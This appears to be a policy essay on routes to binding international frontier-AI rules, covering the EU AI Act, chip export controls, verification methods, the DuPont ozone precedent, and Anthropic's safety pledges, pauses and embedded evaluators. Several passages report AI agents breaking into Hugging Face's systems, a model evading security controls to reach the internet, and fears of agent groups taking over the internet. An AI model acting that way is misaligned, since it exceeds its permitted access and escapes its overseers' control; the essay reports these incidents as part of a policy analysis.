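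Suppose a developer has sales of €40 billion a year, €5 billion of it in Europe. The largest fine would be €1.2 billion, while leaving Europe would cost it the €5 billion every year. It would therefore probably comply, unless the rules cost more than the European business is worth.

The EU also postponed part of the Act in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems: December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, so the delay matters less for frontier AI than it might seem. It could still encourage companies to lobby for another delay.

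The European Commission has started gently: it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its other powers if these fail, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Campaigners and researchers want the Commission to go further, because the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

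The Act also has a gap that more staff would not close. Its rules for models apply only when a developer places a model on the European market, so a company that kept its most capable model for internal research might never come under them.

### Do European rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. The effect is de facto when foreign companies follow the rules outside Europe too, and de jure when foreign governments adopt them. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that the de facto effect will lead to the de jure effect in Guatemala, through the kind of industry lobbying that Kelsey describes.

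The best recent figures come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, reported by Euronews (2026). Of the companies that cited the Act in their disclosures, 47 percent had headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". Even that may overstate it, because a company can mention a law in its annual report without changing how it builds its products.

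Governments have copied less. The CEPA think tank found that the Act had inspired few imitators. Peru was the clearest example, and Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Other countries have adopted parts of the approach. A Barcelona lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* says that the EU, Brazil and South Korea all match a company's duties to the severity of possible harm. But governments could arrive at that idea independently. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) also argues that governments that do copy Europe often do so because of its power, not because they share its values.

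Safety testing should spread more easily than a carbon price. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, it can use the results everywhere at little extra cost, much as a double-hulled tanker could serve any port. But software is easier to withhold than a tanker. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. A developer can also release a more restricted version in Europe.

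The larger difficulty is that the US government loses nothing by continuing to refuse a treaty if OpenAI complies with the Act. The EU also does not offer to relax its rules on AI models in return for a global agreement, whereas it did make such an offer for its carbon charge on flights.

The US government can also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral, France's leading AI developer, among them. These threats covered European digital rules generally, but strict enforcement of the AI Act might bring similar ones. According to Uuk, EU officials now hope that Trump will be easier to persuade because the Democrats won both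 houses of Congress in November. Von der Leyen expects working with Congress to take time.

### A larger market

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that states such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of their proposal. Developers would have to accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

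If the developer in the earlier example earned 40 percent of its revenue in these countries, leaving them would cost it €16 billion a year instead of €5 billion. One shared test would also be cheaper than six national ones. The members would face higher prices, later releases and whatever penalties Washington imposed.

Washington would presumably pressure the members one at a time, as it did before the shipping vote of October 2025. India, Japan and South Korea have just signed Washington's supply-chain declaration and rely on American chips. The coalition also couldn't do much about models that anyone can download. It could ban companies from selling services built on an untested Chinese model, but it couldn't stop people from running a copy at home.

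The members could make the condition more useful by agreeing to accept any foreign test that met a published standard. An American developer could then satisfy the whole coalition with one American test, and would have a reason to ask Washington to require the same test of its competitors. Otherwise, the coalition might get safer products in its own markets but no change in the American position.

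### What Washington can switch off

The United States has a different source of leverage. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and factories in Taiwan make them with equipment that includes American technology. Since October 2022, Washington has used this leverage to keep China from buying the most advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese models and models anyone can download trail the frontier by around eight months.

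Nvidia loses sales under US chip export controls, and China can retaliate against them. In October 2025, after Washington extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In November, the two governments suspended both measures for a year. A month later, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. He gave up part of the restriction for money rather than for any promise about AI safety.

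Chip controls could support a treaty if Washington offered to ease them in return for limits and inspections. But Washington uses them mainly to stay ahead, and the Institute for Progress recommends tightening them to give the United States more time and leverage. Washington has no reason to ease the controls if it values its lead more than a treaty, and Beijing gains nothing from signing if it expects them to continue regardless.

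Beijing also has a reason to refuse a limit on training while it is behind, because the limit could keep it there. Inspectors would learn how many chips China has, which would help anyone trying to restrict its supply. A more promising offer would let China buy advanced chips for data centres that both countries could monitor. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The offer would lose value as China's own chips improved, and Congress might well call it a gift to a rival.

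Washington can also cut off access to models, as it did on 12 June 2026 with an order against foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even foreign nationals inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, so the company disabled both models for everyone. The government thought it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find too. The National Law Review's *Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

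The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release. The order helped to produce something close to pre-release testing at one company, but it led to no law and no commitment from another government.

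The order alarmed American allies. The EU had to ask the White House for access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for greater European autonomy. The law professor Théodore Christakis argued that the order, whether a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. His reading fits the events, since Washington demanded nothing from European governments.

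If Washington wanted something from governments that rely on American models, threatening to withhold the models would probably work, at least until those governments had alternatives. But many of them already favour binding rules. China is the holdout that would matter, and Anthropic does not offer its models there. Withholding American models would therefore put the most pressure on the countries whose consent is easiest to get, and give them a reason to build their own models or buy them elsewhere.

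### If one of the leaders slowed down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They asked for the ability to slow down together. A government could go further by slowing its own developers first and inviting its rival to follow.

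If China kept its present pace, the United States could start with an eight-month lead, stop advancing for six months and still be two months ahead. After a year, it would be four months behind. China might slow too, however, because some Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models. A short halt with a fixed end would therefore risk part of the American lead, while an open-ended halt could lose all of it.

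Whether the rival matched the halt would depend partly on how dangerous it thought racing was. Suppose each country gets 4 if both slow down. If the rival races on alone, it gains a lead worth 6, but with probability $p$ it loses control of its own system, which costs it 20. Racing on is then worth

$$6 - 20p,$$

which is less than 4 only if $p$ is above 10 percent. A rival that puts the danger at 5 percent expects 5 from racing and uses the gap. One that puts it at 15 percent expects only 3 and slows down too.

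The halt might change that estimate. If the leading country gave up revenue and part of its lead, others could infer that it had seen something worrying, as in Brandt's model of pollution cuts. But Beijing might instead conclude that Washington had given in to voters who dislike data centres. The leading country would do better to publish the test results that had worried it.

China is behind, so it has more to gain from continuing, as the United States did in 1985, when it wanted new warheads. If China slowed first, the United States could extend its lead, and Trump has said that beating China is a priority, which suggests that he would. If one government slows, the other is more likely to follow if both have just had a serious accident, or if both have finished a generation of models and neither needs to start the next right away.

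*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, competing teams can give up safety for speed. The danger grows with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. Verification should therefore show whether a rival is keeping a limit while revealing as little as possible about how capable its models are.

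### What an inspector would have to show

The Institute for Progress describes several methods that might do this. Each leaves a gap that a determined cheat could try to use.

| What the other side needs to know | Possible method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is a known data centre training a large model? | Meters that infer the type of work from power use | The operator may disguise training as other work |
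| Are the chips doing what their owner reports? | Secure features in the chips, or repeating a random sample of the work | Someone may tamper with the hardware |
| Do confidential records show a breach? | An AI inspector that reports only the answer and then loses its memory | Both sides must trust the inspector |
| Does the country have secret data centres? | Satellites, spies and records of chip sales | Small sites and smuggled chips |

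Random checks can detect forbidden training runs where inspectors have access to the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips regularly store traces of the models they are training, so that inspectors can examine a sample. If one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about. A country could fit 10,000 chips into a fairly ordinary data centre and reach Europe's threshold in a month. A run a hundred times larger would need a million chips to finish in a month, which would be much harder to hide.

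A limit on training would also miss some of the progress that worries people. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year. They can also use existing models to do research without a large training run. An agreement on automated research would have to cover that work, which is hard to distinguish from serving customers by measuring power use.

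None of these methods is ready. The Institute for Progress says barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, by some optimistic measures. It thinks a reliable international agreement today would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. The United States could already enforce a limit at home through the courts, but this might disadvantage its companies against Chinese ones.

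The institute wants American companies and the government to build a pilot data centre whose use outsiders could verify, and to let teams try to cheat on mock agreements in small clusters. The United States could do this alone without slowing down. The precedent is Project Vela, the American programme for monitoring Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. If the pilot worked, Chinese officials could study the method without having to trust an American promise, but it would not make either government want a limit.

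### A treaty without the leaders

Canada showed with landmines that a government can leave a consensus forum and get a treaty quickly. Willing states could do the same for frontier AI, but if the United States and China stayed out, the treaty could not tell OpenAI or DeepSeek what to train at home. It could bind four things on its members' own territory:

- developers based there, such as Mistral in France;
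- data centres there, including any that American companies rent;
- models sold there or bought by their governments;
- reports of incidents that affect their people or networks.

This would cover more of the industry than a list of developers suggests, because some of the likely members also supply hard-to-replace equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that only international bodies that control a bottleneck can compel cooperation. She doubts that computing power, data or code could be that bottleneck, because developers can build, steal or copy them, citing DeepSeek as an example. Chipmaking machines are harder to copy than any of these.

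Members could in principle sell such equipment only for making chips that go to inspected data centres. They would lose sales, and Washington could retaliate by restricting its own part of the supply chain, since ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that the company makes in California. The Dutch and South Korean governments also depend on the United States for defence. Using this leverage in a treaty would therefore be much more hostile than the mine ban, and members would need to be very worried before they tried it.

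A milder treaty might still draw others in later. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI treaty could similarly reserve shared test results, incident warnings and easier market access for members. Bayer would limit it to warning systems, basic safety requirements and a crisis procedure for preventing catastrophe, and leave out human rights and other values on which states disagree. That might make it easier for China to join, though it would not address Trump's objection to international control.

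The choice of founding members matters too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that democracies coordinate their rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group could not see what happens in other countries, and that those countries would not feel bound by rules they had no part in writing. He wants a UN process on verification instead. His objection is strong if the aim is to limit China, but a small group could at least test common standards while a wider one debated them.

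### From state law to treaty

The remaining route starts inside the United States. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Ryan notes that Anthropic supported transparency legislation in both states and in Illinois in 2025.

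A state gives up little by passing a frontier AI law, because developers can't easily leave California, where several of them have their headquarters. The retaliation has come from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. But earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

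Developers that face several state laws have a reason to ask Congress for one national rule, as shipowners wanted one rule for tankers. They may want that rule to be weaker than California's law and to replace it. The Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. A serious accident could quickly change how members vote, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did for double hulls.

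A federal law would help produce an international rule mainly if it applied to every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever the developer was based. American companies would then want foreign competitors to face the same tests at home, and other governments would have a reason to negotiate standards that the United States would accept. Congress could also instruct the administration to seek agreements, as it did in a 1989 law on shrimp and sea turtles. But the president conducts the negotiations, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind, a federal law probably can't lead to a binding international rule that includes the United States before the next president takes office in January 2029.

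## Could one developer's commitment lead to binding international rules?

A company can't sign a treaty, so a developer that wants binding international rules has to work through other companies and governments. It first makes a pledge that requires it to give something up. Rivals copy the pledge, perhaps because employees, customers or officials press them to. Once most of them follow the practice, it becomes an industry standard. Legislatures then make it compulsory, and governments that require it at home write it into an international rule. This process can fail at any step. The pledge can also weaken along the way, if rivals copy only the easy part or a law requires only what the least willing company already does.

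DuPont, the American chemical maker, is the best-known example of a company helping to bring about a treaty, in its case the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

### What DuPont did, and when

In the 1970s DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which went into spray cans, refrigerators and foams. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont replied in newspaper advertisements that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Under this commitment, DuPont itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

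The US government acted before DuPont did, banning CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. A few other countries took similar steps, but the large European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont looked for substitutes for the remaining uses but cut back the research around 1980, when further American rules began to look unlikely.

In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users, and DuPont itself, supported an international limit on CFCs. A year later the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use by the end of the century, which was considerably more than DuPont had asked for. On 4 March 1988 the company's chairman told three US senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In June 1990 governments agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000.

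James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the few companies able to develop substitutes for CFCs needed regulation to profit from them. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and substitutes promised better margins, but customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret and wanted a treaty to create a market for them, as the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). That explanation is less convincing, because DuPont had let its research lapse and said in 1986 that substitutes would take about five years.

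The science explains DuPont's 1988 decision better than its 1986 one. British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but measurements didn't firmly tie it to CFCs until late 1987. On 15 March 1988, between the chairman's letter and the company's reversal, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

The threat of American regulation best explains why DuPont asked for an international limit on CFCs in 1986. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, and the settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American producers had lost their home market for aerosols in 1978 while European competitors kept theirs, and a treaty would at least bind them both.

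DuPont's commitments therefore followed national law, and the company promised to stop production only after governments had signed a treaty. That promise probably made it easier to tighten the treaty in 1990, because it showed that the largest producer expected to manage without CFCs. An AI developer is in a weaker position than DuPont was. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell substitutes. Frontier models are most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and neither has a substitute to offer if it holds a model back.

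### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first of its kind and notes that other leading companies then released their own versions. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

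Such promises were often vague and had little research behind them. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended them in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) as first drafts that companies could try out and improve, since mature methods could take decades to develop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes this kind of imitation to a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, suspects that some recruits may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Governments also pressed for such policies. Britain asked leading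 developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, so rivals might have written something similar without Anthropic.

The idea reached an international meeting within eight months. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, made the Seoul commitments, promising to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025. In 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, a few of which were not among the sixteen. Each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

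Two laws then built on these documents. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework much like the ones they already had, and to proceeding with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the largest developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow their published framework.

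Company policies influenced the content of both laws, although they did not cause the European one, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The California law's origins also weaken it, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its more ambitious policy outside it.

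### Dropping the promise to pause alone

Anthropic has weakened its own policy more than once. In 2023 it promised to define the requirements for its fourth safety level before reaching the third. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model at the third level without defining the fourth as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

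The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when a new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. GovAI reports that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all frontier developers do, and a company that slowed alone would fall behind. But both points were equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The revision also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competition.

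Other companies had copied the practice of publishing a safety policy, but this did not make it much safer for Anthropic to stop alone. Anthropic withdrew the most burdensome part of its pledge, which is a serious problem for the chain from one developer's commitment to binding international rules.

### Pauses after a break-in

In June 2026 Anthropic argued for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began to improve itself too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. AI company employees made a similar case in their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and reports that both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

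In August both companies said they had paused some kinds of training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Some people in the industry credited the letter. But in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed less severe incidents of its own. These incidents are a simpler explanation for the pauses, and they probably also made the letter more persuasive. OpenAI delayed training again in September, after one of its models got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

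Amodei set out a broader plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
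- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. This was sensible for a company acting alone, because letting evaluators in harms it much less than falling behind would, and other companies could use the evaluators' findings to check any later promise to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, while Sam Altman of OpenAI went further and promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

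On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

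The accord is some evidence that a pledge can spread, since six companies accepted outside scrutiny within three weeks of Amodei's essay. But it also weakened the pledge, because a company could comply by hiring an auditor for a yearly review, whereas an evaluator based at the company can notice things between reviews.

### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October Anthropic described how it was carrying out its commitment. Six people from METR had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings but could remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR could publicly object to the removals.

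Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do only narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI was slower, and in mid-October it had still only promised its scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. By December, thezvi credited the companies with letting evaluators in but thought the access fell short of what they had promised.

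METR has already published a finding relevant to the case for slowing down. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI itself was much of the reason (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Publishing this estimate is a weak test of METR's independence, because faster progress may alarm a regulator but please an investor. A better test would be a finding, just before a model's launch, that the model was too dangerous to release.

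### Five proposals for Congress

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asks Congress for a law based on five principles and lists the steps Anthropic has already taken. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes all five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The right-hand column below gives Anthropic's own account of its steps, which outsiders have only partly checked.

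| What the law would require | What Anthropic says it does |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments when a company releases a frontier model, starts training one or starts using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and audits by agencies or licensed third parties, with official power to block a model | Has promised federal authorities new models to test before release |
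| Embedded evaluators | Has given six METR staff employee-like access |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | Is trying a 14-day wait, with safety research exempt |
| Official power to stop training or deployment when safeguards lag behind capabilities | Has delayed training its next model and paused general release of new frontier models |

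Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company won't put new frontier models on general release until it is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems.

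Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic releases a model, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company would have started training in November, since large technical projects often run late for ordinary reasons. METR's staff might be able to confirm the original schedule. The figure for security fixes means little unless we know how many of the problems were serious.

The waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the pace of research and the new one would triple it. During a 90-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 180 days of unaided research instead of 270. With the new model, it could make up the missing 90 days of work in a month. Anthropic's 14-day wait would set it back by less than five days. The setback would be larger if each new model sped up research by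 much more than the last, which is also when people would most need time to study it.

### Why rivals may not follow

When one developer waits, its rivals gain, which is a competitive form of the free-riding problem. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI responded to Amodei's essay the same day with its own proposals, including limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz does not report a matching delay.

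A short delay might still influence rivals if it cost less than they feared. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. The rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because the essay also described Claude helping Anthropic replace outside software, and shares in several software companies fell that day.

The developers could agree to slow down together, but competition law limits agreements between rivals. American courts are very hostile to deals that restrict output, and good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, although the society argued that low bids would endanger the public. If Anthropic waits, OpenAI can independently decide to match it without raising this problem, but an agreement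 between their executives on how long to wait might raise it. Companies can, however, lawfully campaign together for a law that would make all of them wait.

This may be partly why Amodei wants government support for his second step. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet to establish standards and best practices, but a voluntary accord can't exempt them from competition law. Only Congress could give them a secure exemption.

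Pledges may also persuade governments that a law is unnecessary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text leaves more room for regulation, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. California passed its law two years after Anthropic's first policy, with Anthropic's support, so pledges don't always displace legislation. They can make a law easier to write and cheaper to obey. In Washington, however, a president who dislikes regulation can cite the accord as an alternative to it.

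### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that companies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers would then learn of the result and pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume only after someone had investigated the danger and the models had met a safety threshold. Because a failed test triggers the pause, it would be narrower than a general moratorium.

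| Version | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Companies publish test results and the public presses them to stop | Nobody can enforce it |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract with penalties | It may break competition law, and a company could pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests every company's models and tells all of them to pause when one fails | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
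| Legal requirement | A regulator orders the pause and decides when it ends | A legislature has to pass the law |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They hoped that having each company contract separately with the auditor would avoid the competition law problem, though they noted that they were not specialists in that law. This may be optimistic, because in the Apple e-books case American courts found that publishers had conspired even though each had signed a separate contract with Apple.

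They also saw that a lagging company might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up. In the mutual-auditor version, the auditor would therefore need tests that a competitor couldn't influence. A pause also wouldn't help much if the model that failed was already dangerous enough for someone to steal and misuse.

The 2026 delays fit the voluntary version, since each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. If METR worked inside several companies, it would be well placed to become a mutual auditor, but it would need the right to tell one company about another's failed test and to say when work could resume. Anthropic's arrangement gives METR only access and the right to publish. Amodei's second and fifth principles are closest to the legal version, although under them an agency could block one company's model without stopping the others.

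### What the critics say

One charge, which Alberto lists among the common readings of the September essay, is that Anthropic was advertising itself before selling shares. The essay came two months before an offering that raised $81 billion. The charge fits the November steps less well because they came after the sale, but a listed company still cares about its share price, and safety may help it win customers and recruits. Alberto took Amodei's worries at face value because he thought the plan had flaws even if Amodei was sincere.

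Freedom Bunker relays two complaints from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He accuses the large developers, which can afford the lawyers, of trying to write rules that would keep others out. He also objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The first charge has some force, because the proposed law would cover companies at or near the frontier. It would presumably spare a firm like Argil but not a new company trying to reach the frontier. Still, DuPont stood to profit from the ozone rules and they protected the ozone layer anyway, which suggests that rules can serve their purpose even when they benefit a large company. Answering the complaint about officials would require courts and fixed procedures, and Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants any power to block a model to follow clear procedures.

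Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but the company would judge for itself whether that condition had been met, as DuPont did. The blogger thezvi asks how Anthropic would learn it was wrong and whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone, and also doubts that mandatory risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them.

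The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Amodei does want to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also wants the United States to pursue safety agreements with Beijing, and he welcomed the incident hotline that the two governments announced in September. Washington can pursue both, but the chip controls make Beijing less likely to agree to safety measures.

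The charge matters most at the last step, where China would have to accept a rule that began as American company practice. Zhipu AI joined the Seoul commitments, so at least one Chinese developer has adopted a standard that began with an American company. But Zhipu's promise was voluntary and it could set its own thresholds, whereas Amodei's proposals would put outsiders inside the company and let officials stop its work.
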